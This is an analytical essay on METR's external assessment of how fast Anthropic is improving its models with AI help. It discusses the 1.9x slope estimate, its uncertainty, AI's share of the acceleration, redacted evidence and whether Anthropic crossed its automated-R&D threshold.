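Anthropic's August risk report covered February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) notes that Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI assistance, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without it.

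Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was closer to the threshold, at just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

Mowshowitz cites speed-up figures from two system cards published in the autumn, at least 1.5x from the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x from the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. He compares the 1.7x directly with METR's later estimate of 1.9x and attributes the increase to the newer internal models that METR included.

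These figures don't all measure the same thing. The August statement is about how much AI contributes, which requires a guess about how fast Anthropic would progress without it. A ratio of slopes measures acceleration from all causes, so it requires no such guess. A company can therefore report a slope ratio of 2 and still be right to deny that AI has doubled its pace of progress.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

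METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, which amounts to roughly half a year of one person's work. The staff held about 15 interviews and met often with the two Anthropic researchers who METR believes know the most at the company about measuring the acceleration.

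Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for internal models, along with sample tasks and graded answers. METR also saw records of algorithmic efficiency, training computation, headcount, merged code and spending on AI agents, as well as data attributing progress to particular staff members. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

The internal scores mattered because Anthropic had stronger models than the public could use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them under the codenames METR received. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. These later models make it hard to argue that Mythos Preview was one jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, though Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models can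 still argue this. METR's capability update later in November can't be used to check this point, because Kinniment and colleagues tested only public models for it.

METR could put released and unreleased models on the same timeline by using the day most Anthropic employees gained access to each one. Mixing internal dates with launch dates would distort the measured rate of progress. Suppose staff get a model in April, the public gets it in June, and staff get its successor, which scores 10 points higher, in October. The rate between the two internal dates is 20 points a year, but using the first model's public launch date instead would raise it to 30.

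METR analysed records but neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa. Its estimate therefore depends on scores that Anthropic measured itself. The sample tasks and answers allowed a partial check, but METR couldn't tell whether Anthropic had drawn out the older models' abilities as thoroughly as the newer ones'. If better agent software came into use only recently, some of the models' apparent progress comes from the software. That may still count as progress in capabilities, but it makes the comparison with earlier years less fair.

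METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### The range around 1.9

In METR's main analysis, AECI scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before that.

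The interval's lower end is well above 1, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the analyst's choice of which models to include, or for the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR tried other reasonable choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean the pace had hardly changed, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

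Including models from all developers lowered the figure from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the 1.9 comes from an unusually weak starting period. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' data a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. The public data can't show which explanation is right.

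Most of the METR staff on the project judged, from all the evidence they had seen and not only the index result, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The team had disagreements, and METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

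METR had some reason to expect a smaller number. AI research has diminishing returns and depends on computing power, so doubling a company's overall pace of progress should take a very large increase in anything other than computing power. Mowshowitz says that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. This makes the result somewhat more convincing than if they had expected it, although it is no substitute for seeing the data.

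The finding applies only to "well-specified tasks", which limits it considerably. A benchmark has to state its goal and grade the answer, so models may be improving much faster at graded work than at the open-ended work that the agents failed at in the shadow evaluations. Naam makes the same objection to benchmark forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, but he uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it hadn't published anything as detailed. His criticism is therefore a reason to doubt what the AECI measures, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's progress failed to speed up. METR lists the index's focus on checkable tasks as one reason its estimate may be too high. But it also notes that growth in the AECI has at times understated the growth in models' real effects.

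### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's training computation didn't start growing faster. If a company triples its training computation every year both before and after October 2025, that growth contributes to both slopes but can't explain why the later one is steeper. Similarly, hiring can explain an acceleration only if the company hires faster than it used to or starts hiring much better people.

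Some of METR's interviewees pointed to hiring, and one researcher called it probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Another said that with AI, researchers now test many more ideas, including some that once didn't seem worth a day or two of coding. Both may be right about their own teams. Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much hiring could explain. If a company doubled its research staff beyond its usual growth, and each new person was as useful as an existing one, overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast, which is a third of the acceleration in the index.

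METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share must have grown since then. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share.

If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its old level, which is short of doubling it. The speed-up added 0.9 times the old pace, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72.

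Anthropic's policy requires a slightly different calculation, because it compares today's pace with the pace Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI. Without AI, the company would still have the other 20% of the acceleration, so its pace would be 1.18. Its actual pace of 1.9 is about 1.6 times that. The table repeats this calculation for other figures.

| Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 | If AI explains all the acceleration | If AI explains 80% | If AI explains 60% |
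|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 1.9x | 1.9x | 1.6x | 1.4x |
| 3x | 3x | 2.1x | 1.7x |

If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the total speed-up must reach about 2.7x for AI to double the pace. If AI accounts for 60%, the total must reach 6x. If it accounts for half or less, AI cannot double the pace, however large the total speed-up. METR's range therefore includes cases where AI doubles the pace and cases where it doesn't, and the estimate of AI's share, METR's least certain number, matters as much as the slope.

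The result could also be too low, because AI was already helping during the baseline period. Claude wrote most of Anthropic's merged code in the last quarter of 2025, and some of that help must have begun earlier. If AI made the average pace of the baseline period 10% faster, the total speed-up relative to a period with no AI help is 1.9 × 1.1, or about 2.1, and AI's contribution rises from 1.6 to about 1.8.

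METR was told that AI mostly accelerates research by assisting people. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". This fits METR's warning, in its review of Anthropic's February report, that research could speed up substantially well before AI fully automates it.

### An older baseline

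METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, which was already a period of fast progress. Epoch AI's separate index, which follows the best models from all developers, began rising about 1.9 times as fast as before in April 2024. If Anthropic's earlier progress followed the same pattern, its present pace is about 3.6 times (1.9 × 1.9) its pace before April 2024.

This matters for Anthropic's February 2026 threshold, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Measured against a similar baseline, a company at 3.6x is far above the required 2x. But an ordinary year in 2024 or 2025 would also have come close, with 1.9 years' worth of progress at the older rate and fairly little help from AI. Because ordinary progress nearly meets the threshold, reaching it would be weak evidence of runaway automation, so Anthropic had good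 reason to abandon that baseline in April.

The current policy compares Anthropic's current rate of progress with its fastest progress before significant AI help, which favours a recent baseline like METR's. Anthropic still has to decide which generations of models were developed without significant AI help. Each generation it excludes moves the baseline back towards the slower years, so with an early enough baseline, Anthropic would cross this part of the threshold even if its current rate of progress stayed the same.

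Multiplying the two ratios is only a rough guide, since Epoch AI and Anthropic use different benchmarks and Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. A trend for the whole industry can also speed up even if no company does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 as Anthropic's share of the total increased. An index of the best available models could similarly steepen when a faster-moving company takes the lead.

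### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Its findings did depend on the redacted material, which includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts that METR considered. The public AECI analysis is therefore only part of METR's case, and METR found other parts more informative.

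Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He said the company is still assessing this trade-off.

His argument is strong for descriptions of methods but weaker for rates alone, because a rival that learned how much more efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become would still have to find out how Anthropic did it. Such a figure might help investors and competitors judge Anthropic's position, but that is a commercial reason for secrecy, not a safety reason. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it.

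Redaction also affects how far readers can rely on METR's judgement. METR admits that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised them anyway, which is mildly reassuring, but an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill is in a difficult position when the evidence is ambiguous. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so outsiders still have only Anthropic's own figures.

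One way around the problem is to show the full report to someone with legal authority and a duty of confidentiality. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A second group of evaluators with the same access would be another check, since the uncertainty is partly about how to combine the evidence, which METR's staff disagreed about.

### The dispute over the threshold

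On the same day, METR published a separate review of the automated R&D section of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. These conclusions are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before models become dangerous.

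METR based part of its criticism on the private report. Brinsa writes that METR used the report's figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, because no method available to Anthropic can distinguish 1.97 from 2.00 when a different assumption about task difficulty can move an estimate from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was defensible if read literally, but it gave no indication that the company thought it might already have passed that threshold.

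The wording also delayed public knowledge of METR's doubts until 5 November, 16 weeks after the date they referred to. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate, it made as much progress in those weeks as it previously would have in more than seven months, and it finished training two or three new models.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, she said that, on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed. Her view is easier to defend for October than for July, because the evidence by October included the newer internal models. It also depends on how strictly one reads the condition about a world without AI. On METR's central figures, Anthropic's total pace is close to double the best earlier pace, but AI's own contribution is nearer to 1.6x or 1.7x,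 so on a strict reading the company is still short of the threshold. But the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects, and a company that is near 1.9x and sees no obstacle to going faster would have trouble explaining why it doesn't expect to reach 2x.

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but didn't say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's own analysis of its pace of progress, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and it told investors that it had met the threshold, a conclusion that relied partly on future models. Reaching that conclusion doesn't require deciding whether the true figure in July was 1.9 or 2.1, and it leaves open when the company should have reached it.

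### Whether faster progress leads to still faster progress

Anthropic's threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, so the trend must also seem likely to accelerate further. A doubling measured once can't show this. Better models speed up research, but each improvement may take more research than the last, and whether progress accelerates further depends on which effect is stronger.

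Suppose a company takes 12 months to gain ten index points, and each ten-point gain makes its research 1.3 times as fast. If each ten-point gain takes 1.2 times as much research as the last, the next three take 11.1, 10.2 and 9.4 months. If each takes 1.4 times as much, they take 12.9, 13.9 and 15 months. The AI is equally helpful in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the research needed for each gain grows more slowly than research speed. A July 2026 METR note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discusses a paper that models this feedback and whether it could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

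METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, chips or data would stop progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it has little confidence in that assessment and has not ruled out a bottleneck. Mowshowitz goes further, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that the feedback stays strong, which is uncertain.

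A slope that keeps getting steeper would be direct evidence of feedback. METR says it may have underestimated the acceleration, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently risen again. It will take time to confirm such a change with the index. If the old rate was 10 points a year and Anthropic went from 1.9 to 2.5 times that rate, its models would be only 3 points higher after six months than if the pace had stayed the same. A single percentage point near the top of a saturated benchmark can change the index by that much.
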